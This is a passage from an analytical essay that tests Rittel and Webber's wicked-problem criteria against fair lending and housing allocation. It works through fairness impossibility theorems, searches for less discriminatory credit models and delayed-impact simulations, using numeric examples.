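Expert ratings are good evidence of whether specialists use a term consistently, but weaker evidence about the problems themselves. For example, half the experts might think lending is fair when lenders treat identical applicants identically, while the other half think it is fair when groups have similar approval rates. Each expert would have a clear formulation of the problem, so they might all say it has one, and the average score would indicate a well-defined problem. The survey would reveal the disagreement only if it also asked each expert to write down their formulation.

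Experts are also only one of the parties who judge a policy, and under criterion 3 their judgment counts no more than that of a tenant or a rejected applicant. Researchers have to study borrowers and banks, rather than rely on experts' opinions, to establish whether a bad loan decision is reversible or whether a remedy that worked at one bank will work at another.

### Paralysis, excuses and small wins

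Other critics worry about how the label affects the people who use it. ANZSOG's *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021), a summary for public managers of a paper by the policy researchers John Alford and Brian Head, lists several faults in the way people talk about wicked problems. If officials see a problem as a tangle that cannot be defined, they do not know where to start. If they believe only a transformation will do, they feel pressed to act on a large scale and have no time to develop small measures slowly. Counting anything less than transformation as failure also means that they will nearly always fail.

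In *Weaknesses of wickedness*, Noordegraaf, Douglas and colleagues (2019) also criticise the usual remedies. Using counterterrorism and forced migration as examples, they argue that writers on wickedness romanticise collaboration and learning, leave out people's daily experience and are unclear about what managers should do. They would keep the concept but study it in the routines of particular workplaces. For lending, this would mean watching how a busy underwriter handles an incomplete file. In *A critical assessment of the wicked problem concept*, Termeer, Dewulf and Biesbroek (2019) are more even-handed. They credit the concept with inspiring research in many fields, but attribute some of the confusion about it to its many definitions.

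The label could also excuse failure. A bank whose adverse impact ratio has been 0.75 for years might tell its regulator that fairness is a wicked problem that nobody can solve. Rittel and Webber largely rule out this defence, since their tenth criterion is that planners are responsible for the consequences of their actions. But they also say that there is no ultimate test of a solution, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account.

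Evaluators must judge solutions to problems that have no solutions, knowing that more effort might always have produced a better response. Termeer and Dewulf (2018), in *A small wins framework*, call this an evaluation paradox. They propose judging progress by small wins, in a way that energises rather than paralyses the people involved. A lender achieves a small win when it starts counting rent payments and approves some applicants it would have turned away. The proposal answers the worry about paralysis better than the worry about excuses, because a bank can collect easy wins for years without changing the policies that exclude most people. An evaluator would at least have to ask whether each win made the next one easier.

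Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, also want a more realistic standard of success. They think "solving" such problems is impossible and perhaps unnecessary, and they would count improvement or better management as progress. Head (2022), in *After half a century of ‘wicked’ policy problems*, likewise argues for managing such problems rather than trying to solve them.

### Degrees of wickedness

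Alford and Head's main proposal is a three-by-three grid. The rows show how much decision makers know about the problem and its solution. In the bottom row they understand both, in the middle row they understand the problem and its causes but don't know the solution, and in the top row they know neither.

The columns describe the people involved. In the left column, they share what they know and have compatible interests. In the middle column, each party holds part of the knowledge, but they broadly agree about the problem and the possible solutions. In the right column, the parties know different things and have conflicting interests. Tame problems are at the bottom left and wicked ones at the top right.

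ANZSOG's summary also lists six conditions that make a problem more likely to be wicked: structural complexity, things nobody can know, knowledge scattered among many parties, framing that gives some facts too much or too little attention, conflicting interests, and power distributed so that strong parties can overwhelm weak ones.

The grid does not rank every pair of problems by wickedness. In nine of the 36 possible pairs of cells, one cell is higher and the other is further to the right, so the grid does not determine which holds the more wicked problem. For example, a disease that everyone wants to cure but nobody understands is in the top left, and a tax that everyone understands and half the country resents is in the bottom right. This may not matter much, because research would help with the disease and negotiation with the tax.

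More importantly, the rows depend on what is clear to the decision makers. In 1955, an urban renewal official might have put slum clearance in the bottom row, with slums as the problem and demolition as the solution. The columns would have corrected this only if the official had counted the residents among the people involved. A bank that grades its own fairness problems could make the same mistake.

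Newer work keeps the two dimensions and alters one of them. ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026) summarises a review by Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco, who sort problems by the divergence among stakeholders and by the complexity of the system, meaning how many parts interact and how unpredictably. Their examples come from the COVID-19 pandemic:

| | Little divergence among stakeholders | Much divergence |
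|---|---|---|
| **Manageable system** | Delivering food to vulnerable people during lockdowns | Setting rules for remote work |
| **Complex system** | Allocating hospital resources to patients | Managing the pandemic's effects on mental health |

The reviewers recommend more analysis and coordination where the system is complex, and more attention to trust and inclusive decisions where people differ. The change of axis matters in lending, where nobody can find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. That uncertainty makes a problem more wicked on Alford and Head's list of conditions, but it adds little to the system's complexity because the missing fact is a simple one.

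### Four tasks on Alford and Head's grid

Suppose a credit bureau's software sometimes splits the file of a person with two surnames, so half the person's repaid loans are missing. Hispanic applicants, who more often have two surnames, get lower scores as a result. An analyst can find the split files, merge them using dates of birth and addresses, and check the result against lenders' account records. The bureau, the lenders and the applicants each hold part of the information, but nobody benefits much from a wrong file. This task belongs in the bottom row and the middle column.

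The analyst can also finish the repair. If a lender approved 60 percent of Hispanic applicants and 80 percent of white applicants, and the repair raises the first figure to 62 percent, the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.775. The files are now correct, but the ratio is still below four-fifths, and addressing the rest of the gap is a separate task.

Deciding how far lending should offset a historical wealth gap is much harder. Lenders could help with down payments or relax their thresholds, or the government could give families money and leave lending as it is. Nobody knows which of these would do the most good over a generation. People also disagree about whether a private lender owes anything for what other lenders and officials did decades ago. Applicants from the disadvantaged group, applicants just above the present threshold, shareholders and taxpayers all have different interests.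 Lenders hold most of the data and power. Framing matters too, because a lender sees every default but can't see which rejected applicants would have repaid.

All of this puts the task in the right column, but the row is debatable. Someone who thinks historians and economists have explained the wealth gap well enough would choose the middle row, while someone who thinks people still disagree about what the problem is would choose the top one.

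Housing has tasks of both sorts. For example, a housing authority's rules might set rent at 30 percent of a tenant's income after deducting $480 a year for each child, while its software leaves out the deduction. A family with three children would then be overcharged $36 a month, which is 30 percent of $1,440 spread over a year. The authority has the family sizes on file and could correct the rents within days. This is about as tame as policy problems get, although refunds for past years might start an argument over the budget.

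In another hypothetical case, the same city cleared a Black neighbourhood in the 1950s, and its council must decide whether descendants of the displaced families should get priority for new affordable homes. Federal statisticians did not count displaced people who lived alone, so the records will miss some of those with a claim. Giving a home to a descendant also means that another household on the waiting list does not get it.

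| Task | What decision makers know | The people involved | Place on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging split credit files | The problem and the solution | Knowledge scattered, interests compatible | Bottom row, middle column |
| Offsetting a wealth gap through lending | Perhaps the problem, not the solution | Divided in knowledge and interests | Middle or top row, right column |
| Correcting a rent formula | The problem and the solution | Knowledge shared, interests mostly compatible | Bottom row, left column |
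| Giving priority to descendants of displaced families | Perhaps the problem, not the solution | Divided in knowledge and interests | Middle or top row, right column |

Merging credit files is more like correcting the rent formula than like the other lending task. "Fair lending" and "affordable housing" are therefore each too broad to be given a single grade of wickedness. A lender could call all of fair lending wicked as an excuse to delay merging the files, or call all of it tame and present the merged files as its answer to the wealth gap.

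A task can also become more or less wicked while people work on it, as Turnbull and Hoppe would expect. An analyst who merges the split files may notice that many applicants still have short credit histories because they pay rent in cash or borrow from relatives. The bureau then has to decide whether such payments should count and what proof to accept. Lenders, landlords and applicants could easily disagree about this, and checking the files against lenders' account records will not settle the disagreement.

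## Mathematical results on choosing a fairness definition and searching for a fairer model

For Rittel and Webber, the wicked part of using an optimisation model is choosing the possible solutions and the measure of performance. A lender who wants a fair model has to choose both, because the candidate models are the possible solutions and the definition of fairness is part of the measure. If lending meets criterion 1 (no definitive formulation), a lender should not be able to pick the definition by mathematics alone. If it meets criterion 6 (no complete list of solutions), no lender should be able to prove that it has considered every candidate. Computer scientists have proved theorems about both points, so these two criteria are easier to test than most.

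### Three definitions of a fair lending model

A model is calibrated if its risk estimates mean the same thing in every group. For instance, among applicants with an estimated 10 percent risk of default, about 10 percent of Black applicants and of white applicants should default. Without calibration, a loan officer would have a reason to treat two people from different groups differently even if they had the same risk estimate.

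Equal error rates are a separate requirement, under which a lender's wrongful denial rate and missed default rate must each be the same across groups. The wrongful denial rate is the share of creditworthy applicants (those who would repay) whom the lender denies. The missed default rate is the share of future defaulters whom it approves.

The third definition, equal approval rates, does not depend on repayment. It requires the lender to approve the same share of applicants from each group, which makes the adverse impact ratio exactly 1.

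These definitions call for different evidence. To compare approval rates, an analyst needs only the lender's decisions and the applicants' groups. Checking calibration also requires repayment records, which exist only for people who got a loan. Error rates depend on whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which nobody observes. This is very close to Rittel and Webber's criterion 1, that the information people need depends on the solution they have in mind.

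### Why the definitions conflict

The conflict between these definitions became famous through a dispute about criminal justice. In 2016, ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that many American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk label meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both races, and both claims were accurate.

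Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such conflicts are nearly unavoidable. In lending terms, they required three things of a model: calibration within each group, the same average risk estimate for future defaulters in both groups, and the same average estimate for future repayers in both groups. The two requirements about averages extend equal error rates to models that produce probabilities. A model can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups default at the same rate.

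A little algebra is enough to see why. Let *p* be a group's default rate, *x* the average risk estimate of its members who will repay, and *y* the average estimate of those who will default. The average estimate for the whole group is (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*. In a calibrated model this must equal the true default rate, so

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, and therefore *p* / (1 − *p*) = *x* / (1 − *y*).

If both groups have the same *x* and *y*, the right-hand side is the same for both, so their default rates must be equal. With default rates of 10 and 20 percent, the left-hand side would be 1/9 for one group and 1/4 for the other, a contradiction. The exception is a perfect model, where *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, because the division is then impossible and the first equation holds for any *p*.

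Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar conflict for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a lender has *N* applicants from one group, with default rate *p* and missed default rate *m*. It denies (1 − *m*)*pN* people who would have defaulted. Let *v* be the share of all denied applicants who would have defaulted. The lender then also denies (1 − *m*)*pN* × (1 − *v*)/*v* people who would have repaid. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* creditworthy applicants gives the wrongful denial rate *w*:

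*w* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

When *v* is the same in both groups, a denial is equally good evidence of default in each. Chouldechova calls this condition predictive parity, and it is the counterpart of calibration for a single cut-off. If *v* and *m* are equal across groups but *p* is not, *w* must differ. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If *v* and *m* were equal, that difference alone would make the rate of false high-risk labels (*w*) 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

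### A worked example with two groups

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom 10 percent would default, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 20 percent would default. In each group, the lender uses its model to deny 60 percent of the applicants who would default, and half of all the applicants it denies would have defaulted.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
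| Would repay | 900 | 800 |
| Denied, would have defaulted | 60 | 120 |
| Denied, would have repaid | 60 | 120 |
| Approved | 880 | 760 |
| Wrongful denial rate | 60/900 = 6.7% | 120/800 = 15% |

The adverse impact ratio is 0.76 ÷ 0.88, or 0.86, so an auditor who uses the four-fifths benchmark would see no cause for concern. Neither would an auditor who checks predictive parity, because half of the denials in each group are correct. But a creditworthy applicant in group B is more than twice as likely to be denied as one in group A. All three findings come from the same 2,000 decisions, and no further calculation can determine which matters most.

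The lender could equalise the error rates by treating group A worse. If it denied another 75 creditworthy people in group A, both wrongful denial rates would be 15 percent, and nobody in group B would be better off. It could instead find better information about group B and cut the wrongful denials there from 120 to 53, lowering the rate to 6.7 percent. This would be a real improvement, but about 69 percent of the people denied in group B would have defaulted if approved, compared with 50 percent in group A. Applicants in group A could then complain that the lender was rejecting them on weaker evidence.

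### Computing the best threshold

Once people agree on what to maximise, the lender's task becomes tame. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive the best threshold from the costs and benefits of each outcome. In a simple case, a lender earns $20,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $80,000 on a default. For an applicant with default risk *r*, the expected profit is

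$20,000 × (1 − *r*) − $80,000 × *r* = $20,000 − $100,000 × *r*,

which is positive when *r* is below 20 percent. The best threshold *t* is therefore 0.20, and any competent analyst can check it.

This calculation includes only the lender's money. Suppose a creditworthy family loses $30,000 in future wealth when the lender turns it down, and a family that defaults loses $50,000. Counting both the lender and the family, approving a good borrower instead of denying the loan is worth $50,000, and approving a bad one costs $130,000. The best threshold rises to 50/180, or about 28 percent. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a bank's best threshold may differ from society's, and that a threshold rule is still the best policy once someone has settled the trade-off between the two. Rittel and Webber called the task of settling such trade-offs wicked.

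The best decision rule depends on which definition of fairness is required, but adding the requirement doesn't make the rule harder to compute. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that the best way to equalise rates of wrongful denial, or of approval, is to set a separate threshold for each group. In their example, which uses the risk of violent reoffending in Broward County, they assume that a court would ideally detain anyone whose risk is above 25 percent. The best thresholds would be 17 and 31 percent if false positive rates had to be equal, and 16 and 31 percent if detention rates did. In both cases the lower threshold applies to white defendants. In lending, separate thresholds would usually amount to disparate treatment.

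### How much the impossibility results matter

Corbett-Davies and Goel think the theorems matter less than people suppose because the conflicting definitions are poor. An error rate is an average over everyone in a group, including people whose applications were never in doubt. In their view, discrimination depends on whether the lender holds everyone to the same standard at the margin. Two groups with different distributions of risk will have different error rates even under the same standard.

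In the worked example, suppose the lender advertises in wealthy suburbs and attracts 1,000 more applicants from group B, all of whom are very safe. It approves them all, and they all repay. The wrongful denial rate in group B falls from 15 percent (120/800) to 6.7 percent (120/1,800), which matches group A's rate, yet the same 120 creditworthy people still have no loan. Corbett-Davies and Goel make this point with an example in which police begin to arrest low-risk people for minor drug offences. The arrests harm those people and their community, but the false positive rate improves.

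Requiring equal error rates can also reward decision-makers for using less information. Among Black defendants in the Broward County data, a model ranked a random violent reoffender as riskier than a random non-reoffender 76 percent of the time. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the information about these defendants until their false positive rate matched that of white defendants. This lowered the figure to 57 percent, when chance would give 50. A court using the blurred data would have detained people largely by chance rather than because they were dangerous.

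Calibration alone does not ensure fair lending. A bank could estimate risk from an applicant's postcode and ignore income and credit history. If Black and white applicants in each postcode default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated. The bank could then redline by refusing creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas, and use the scores as a statistical justification.

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. If they are right, fair lending has something like a definitive formulation, and criterion 1, which says that wicked problems have none, looks doubtful here. The impossibility theorems do not refute their view, because several definitions can conflict even if one of them is correct.

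Their proposal still leaves much to argue about. Someone has to choose the costs that determine the threshold. The most accurate estimates may also require the model to use protected traits. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a model that ignored sex overstated women's risk. A lender who used sex in this way would be engaging in disparate treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. That is a large exception, because many critics of mortgage lending care most about the distribution of wealth.

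The theorems may also matter less if people are content with approximate fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to perfect or the groups' default rates are close to equal. Default rates may well be close when few people default. If they are 1 and 2 percent instead of 10 and 20, and everything else in the worked example stays the same, the wrongful denial rates are 0.6 and 1.2 percent. A lender could reasonably call a gap of 0.6 percentage points negligible, but creditworthy applicants in group B would still face twice the risk of a wrongful denial. The theorems are therefore a much smaller obstacle if unfairness is measured by the difference between the rates than if it is measured by their ratio, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either measure.

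### Green's reply that the frame is too narrow

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, accepts the theorems but rejects the way researchers use them. Researchers look at a single decision, such as whether to detain a defendant, and treat everything before and after it as fixed, which makes the dilemma seem inescapable. Green argues that the dilemma arises outside the decision, because an oppressed group more often has the trait that counts against people and because policy punishes people who have it.

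Reformers can work on either source, by reducing the disparity itself or by making an unfavourable decision less harmful. In Green's example of college admissions, governments could distribute school funding more equally and create more ways to live comfortably without a degree. The equivalents in lending might be policies that help group B build savings, and secure, affordable tenancies for people who cannot get a mortgage. If the groups' default rates became equal, the conflict between the definitions would disappear.

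Green also points out that perfect prediction would not be enough. In the worked example, a perfect model would lead the lender to deny exactly the 100 people in group A and the 200 in group B who would default. The model would be calibrated and make no errors, so it would satisfy every condition in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. The lender would still deny twice as many people from group B as from group A. If group B's higher default rate is due to past discrimination, the lender would be adding to the harm.

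This is little help to a lender that has to decide on applications this week, and a bank cannot equalise family wealth by itself. Corbett-Davies and Goel may share the larger aim. They say that policymakers may try to reduce differences between groups, but that it is misleading to call a model unfair because it measures those differences accurately. Green would reply that a field devoted to fairness should do more than measure them. The two sides could agree on every theorem and every default rate and still disagree about which problem the word "fairness" refers to, and this is better evidence for criterion 1 than the theorems are.

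### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Even people who agree on a definition of fairness have to decide which models to compare. This choice matters legally because a lender with a good business reason for its model can still lose a disparate impact case if the claimant produces a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose.

Such alternatives seem to be common in machine learning. Training usually involves chance, such as random sampling of records, so training the same kind of model twice may produce two models that are equally accurate but have different gaps between groups. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that alternatives exist in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact, and that businesses should therefore have a duty to make reasonable efforts to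 find them.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examined how far mathematics can define and guide the search for a less discriminatory model. If no two applicants are identical, a claimant can always construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on the lender's old data and shows no gap in approval rates between groups of recent applicants. The rule approves everyone in the old data who repaid, and everyone in the recent data. It meets the numerical test but is useless because it contains no information about future applicants. Analysts normally expose such rules by testing them on data they have held back, but the claimant may have seen all the data by the time a case reaches court. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no purely numerical definition is adequate, and that a court has to judge whether the alternative can reasonably be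 expected to perform well on future applicants.

They then considered a lender who says that fairness and accuracy inevitably conflict. A decision rule's score is the share of good applicants it accepts, minus a penalty for the share of bad applicants it accepts. For any population, there is a highest score that a rule with no gap in approval rates can reach. If the lender's own rule scores no higher than that, the lender could switch to a rule with no gap without lowering its score.

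In the worked example, with equal weight on both shares, a perfect rule scores 1. The lender could remove the gap from a perfect rule with the smallest loss in score by turning away 100 of the 900 good applicants in group A, leaving 800 approvals in each group. That is 100 of the 1,700 good applicants overall, so the score falls to 0.94, the critical value. The lender's actual model accepts 1,520 of the 1,700 good applicants and 120 of the 300 bad ones, for a score of 0.89 − 0.40 = 0.49. Because this is below the critical value, a rule with no gap and at least as good a score certainly exists.

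However, the lender could apply the rule that scores 0.94 only if it knew in advance who would repay. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable model cannot reach every point in their analysis. Their theorem refutes the claim that no alternative is mathematically possible, but it doesn't provide a model that uses only the information on an application form.

A lender might also object that the search would take too long. Laufer and colleagues proved that deciding whether a better rule exists is NP-complete, even for a lender with full information about the population. Anyone can check a proposed rule quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Their proof relies on the subset sum problem, where the task is to pick numbers from a list that add up to an exact target. A lender faces a similar problem when it chooses which types of applicant to approve so that the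 gap is as small as possible while profits are maintained.

This kind of hardness does not make a problem wicked, any more than it does in chess. Laufer and colleagues also show that a computer can efficiently get as close to the optimum as desired. If the law counts only improvements above some small minimum, a lender with full information could find a rule that no claimant could improve on by more than that minimum.

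Real lenders have only samples, so Laufer and colleagues also tested a simple search that trains up to 100 similar models and picks the one with the smallest gap on held-back data. On a census dataset common in such research, used to predict who earns more than $50,000, the search reduced the gap for decision trees by 4.5 percentage points on average, with no statistically significant loss of performance. For random forests, which combine many trees, the gap fell by about one percentage point when they retrained on new samples, and performance improved slightly. For logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, both the gap and performance fell. On a smaller dataset of German credit applicants, they found no significant reduction in the gap.

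The search often missed the model with the smallest gap on new data. With random forests, it chose that model less than 40 percent of the time. A lender acting in good faith may therefore reject a model that later proves less discriminatory. For this reason, Laufer and colleagues doubt that firms should be punished for having considered and rejected such a model.

### Whether a lender can show that no alternative exists

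A lender who says there are no alternatives has to rule out all of them, whereas a claimant needs to produce only one. Even that can be difficult for a claimant with limited resources and little information about the contested model, and *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) considers how someone in that position could determine whether an alternative exists.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives lenders a partial answer: a rule for when to stop retraining. The expected gain from one more model is the probability that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The improvement cannot exceed the remaining gap. The paper derives an upper limit on the probability that depends only on the number of models trained and the level of confidence required.

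At 95 percent confidence, the limit is about 7 percent after 101 models and just under 1 percent after 1,001. If the best model so far has a gap of 10 percentage points, training one more model will reduce the gap by at most 0.7 points on average after 101 models, and 0.1 points after 1,001. These limits are conservative because they have to hold whenever the lender decides to stop. The lender can stop when the possible gain is no longer worth the cost of training, and can show the calculation to a court.

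Hays and colleagues tried this on several datasets, including mortgage applications in New York from 2017. The gap between groups often varied by about 20 percentage points from one model to another, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, each further attempt reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. Training about four million models cost roughly $165 in computing time. But the samples had 3,000 records, whereas lenders may have millions. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on larger samples to vary less, which would leave less to gain from retraining.

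The mathematical stopping rule from Hays and colleagues requires the lender to state how much a smaller gap is worth compared with the cost of another model. It is therefore compatible with criterion 2, under which wicked problems have no stopping rule, because stopping still depends on the lender's judgment. Rittel and Webber's planners also stop for reasons outside the problem, when they run out of money or patience. The rule makes the decision to stop explicit, so a regulator can work backwards from when a lender stopped to the value it implicitly placed on reducing the gap.

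The guarantee covers only a training procedure the lender has already fixed. In the New York data, for example, the models predicted whether applicants got a mortgage, not whether they repaid it. However many times an analyst retrains such a model, it still learns to imitate earlier lending decisions. Laufer and colleagues also take the data and the prediction target as given, but they note that a claimant could challenge both or propose an alternative that uses no predictive model.

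*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its case study, recommends comparing different families of model as well as versions of the same one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a statistical test of the hypothesis that no alternative model is at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. With enough data, the test almost never rejects the hypothesis when it is true, and almost always rejects it when some alternative is better by a margin that matters in practice. A lender whose model passes the test therefore has good evidence that no other model of the kind considered would be a significant improvement.

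A lender can show that more retraining is pointless, and perhaps that no model using its present data would do much better. It cannot rule out that someone will think of a new source of data, such as rent payments, or help applicants with their down payments so that fewer of them look risky. Criterion 6 therefore holds for the lender's broader task but not for the search within a fixed procedure. Reports from lenders who search for alternatives give some idea of which task they take on in practice.

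### Ranking people for scarce housing

Housing agencies also have to choose a definition of fairness when they have more applicants than homes. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two simple ways to allocate a scarce resource. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, and holds a lottery in the category where the resource runs out. Under weighted shares, it gives each category a fixed share of the resource.

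Moon and Guha applied both rules to shelter data from a large North American city, giving families priority over single adults. Refugee claimants in the shelters were more likely to be in families, so they benefited even though neither rule mentioned refugees. With enough permanent homes for 5 percent of the shelter population, strict ranking would house 5.5 percent of refugees and 4.4 percent of other residents. The difference is only 1.1 percentage points, but it makes a refugee's chance of getting a home 26 percent higher. If families received 70 percent of the homes and single adults 30 percent, this relative advantage would fall to 13 percent. Moon and Guha chose those weights arbitrarily, so the 13 percent figure illustrates the rule and is not an estimate for any real programme.

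Under strict ranking, relative gaps can become very large when places are very scarce. Suppose an agency houses 40 percent of one group and 1 percent of another. The difference is 39 percentage points, and the ratio is 40 to 1. If the agency houses another 1 percent of each group, the difference stays the same but the ratio falls to about 20 to 1. Moon and Guha suggest that officials may look at the difference and find it acceptable, while people waiting for a home experience something closer to the ratio. A lender and its mortgage applicants could disagree in the same way if the wrongful denial rates for two groups were 0.6 and 1.2 percent, a difference of 0.6 percentage points and a ratio of 2 to 1.

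The choice between differences and ratios thus arises in both fields, but scarcity applies less readily to lending than to housing. A home that goes to one family is unavailable to another, so housing officials who correct an unfair ranking nearly always move somebody else down the list. A lender with enough capital can approve an additional creditworthy applicant without rejecting anyone, so correcting a wrongful denial in group B need not harm group A.

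Neither formula can determine whether families should come first, or whether a gap between refugees and other residents is unfair if it results from that priority. Officials could also use a lottery or serve people in the order they applied, but Moon and Guha don't compare those methods. They do vary the number of homes. Under strict ranking, the gap at first widens as homes are added, because families are served first. It then narrows, and an agency could close it without changing the ranking by building enough homes for everyone.

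## Simulations and long follow-up studies: can a solution be tested or undone?

A lender that has chosen a fairness definition and searched for the best model still has to find out whether borrowers are better off. Criterion 4 (no immediate and no ultimate test) implies that the lender can never fully find out, and criterion 5 (every attempt is a one-shot operation) implies that it cannot learn by trial and error. Both claims are factual, so evidence can count against them. The evidence on lending comes mainly from simulations and short repayment records, while housing researchers have followed families for twenty years or more.

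### When a loan helps the borrower

Early research on algorithmic fairness mostly compared groups at the moment of decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happened to the borrowers next. In their model, a lender approves or rejects each applicant once. Borrowers who repay gain *a* points on their credit score, borrowers who default lose *b* points, and rejected applicants keep the score they had. If an applicant's chance of repaying is *q*, a loan changes the score on average by

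*aq* − *b*(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* > *b*/(*a* + *b*).

Liu and colleagues set *a* at 75 and *b* at 150, so a loan helps on average only if the chance of repayment exceeds 150/225, or 67 percent. The lender in the earlier example, which earned $20,000 on a repaid loan and lost four times as much on a default, has a stricter threshold of 80 percent. A fairness rule can therefore help applicants whose chance of repayment is between 67 and 80 percent, because they would probably benefit from a loan that a lender who cares only about profit would deny them. Below 67 percent, a loan lowers the borrower's score on average.

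Suppose group B has 1,000 applicants. Of these, 300 have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 200 have a 75 percent chance and 500 have a 40 percent chance. On average, a loan raises the scores of the first set by 52.5 points and the second by 18.75, and lowers those of the third by 60. The table shows the average change over the whole group when the lender approves the safest applicants first.

| Approval rate in group B | Average change if rejection costs nothing | Average change if rejection costs 50 points |
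|---|---|---|
| 30% | +15.75 | −19.25 |
| 50% | +19.5 | −5.5 |
| 80% | +1.5 | −8.5 |
| 90% | −4.5 | −9.5 |

Without a fairness rule, the lender approves 30 percent of group B. Suppose a rule requires equal approval rates, and group A is so much larger that the lender keeps group A's rate and raises group B's to match. If the lender approves half of group A, group B's average gain rises from 15.75 to 19.5 points. If it approves 90 percent of group A, it must lend to 400 people in group B who will more likely than not default, and the group's average score falls. Liu and colleagues proved that this danger is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because matching the larger group's rate then costs the lender little.

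Liu and colleagues also ran the model on a sample of about 300,000 credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white consumers. Equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when it cost ten times as much. At the higher ratio, a lender needs a 91 percent chance of repayment to break even, so it approves fewer people in both groups. Equalising wrongful denial rates did not lower the Black group's average score in either case. But Liu and colleagues proved that this rule can lead a lender to approve fewer members of the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone.

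They suggested dropping both rules and choosing the loans that most raise the disadvantaged group's average score, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the lender would approve everyone with a 75 percent chance of repaying and no one riskier, at an expected cost of $5,000 for each of those 200 extra loans. This requires a reliable forecast of how a loan will affect the borrower, which is difficult to produce.

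### Assumptions about rejected applicants

The first column of results in the table assumes that rejection does no harm. Liu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a denied application lowers a credit score only slightly compared with a default. However, a rejected family may also keep paying high rent and fall behind on other debts. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) subtracts 50 points for a rejection in its main simulations. A loan is then better than a rejection when 75*q* − 150(1 − *q*) is above −50, which means a repayment chance above 44 percent instead of 67.

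The last column of the table uses this assumption, which reverses the conclusion about equal approval rates. Under it, approving 90 percent of group B leaves the group better off than approving 30 percent (−9.5 points against −19.25), although the applicants and the rule have not changed. A credit bureau can follow people's scores after a rejection, but it cannot observe what those scores would have been with a loan.

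Valdrighi and colleagues used the same kind of credit-score data to test whether a fairer policy could eventually cost the lender nothing. They simulated 500,000 applicants and compared 200 policies that gave different weights to fairness, defined as a low rejection rate for the group that lenders reject more often. They then judged each policy on the applicants it would face next time, after loans and rejections had changed their scores. The lender's most profitable cut-off for Black applicants was initially a score of about 655. When repayment added 75 points, every policy with a cut-off between about 580 and 655 had a fairer alternative that was at least as good for both the lender and the applicants, and better for at least one of them. With a lower cut-off, some people who had scored just below 655 repaid their loans and returned as safer customers.

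The result depended on how the lender pursued fairness. When Valdrighi and colleagues had the lender aim for equal rejection rates, it also raised the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to 700 and lost good customers. Under this measure of fairness, its losses were lowest when it ignored fairness altogether.

They also found a case in which accuracy was a misleading measure of the lender's performance. They assumed that repayment never raised a score and default lowered it by 150 points, and they counted it as an error to reject an applicant who would have repaid. As the lender approved riskier Black applicants, more of them defaulted, their scores fell, and the lender rejected them the next time. Those rejections were now correct, so accuracy improved while the applicants became less creditworthy.

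Results also depend on the number of rounds simulated. In the simulations in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), equal approval rates at first harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off. An evaluator who stopped early would have missed the later gains.

Working out the consequences of given values of *a* and *b* is a tame problem, since anyone can rerun the simulation and check the result. But this tests the reasoning rather than the policy. Liu and colleagues studied only one round, partly because changes in the wider economy might outweigh the effects of lending decisions over longer periods. Real borrowers live through those changes, so a lender has trouble telling whether its policy or a recession lowered their scores.

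### Loans that nobody made

A lender cannot check most of these assumptions in its own files, because it has no repayment records for loans it did not make. When it tests a new model on last year's applications, it can see whether the new model would be right to reject someone the old model approved, but not whether it would be right to approve someone the old model rejected. A fairer model usually differs from the old one by approving more people from the disadvantaged group, so the old data are least useful for evaluating the most important change.

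The lender could assume that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with similar files. But an underwriter may have rejected them for a reason not in the file, such as doubts about whether a job would last.

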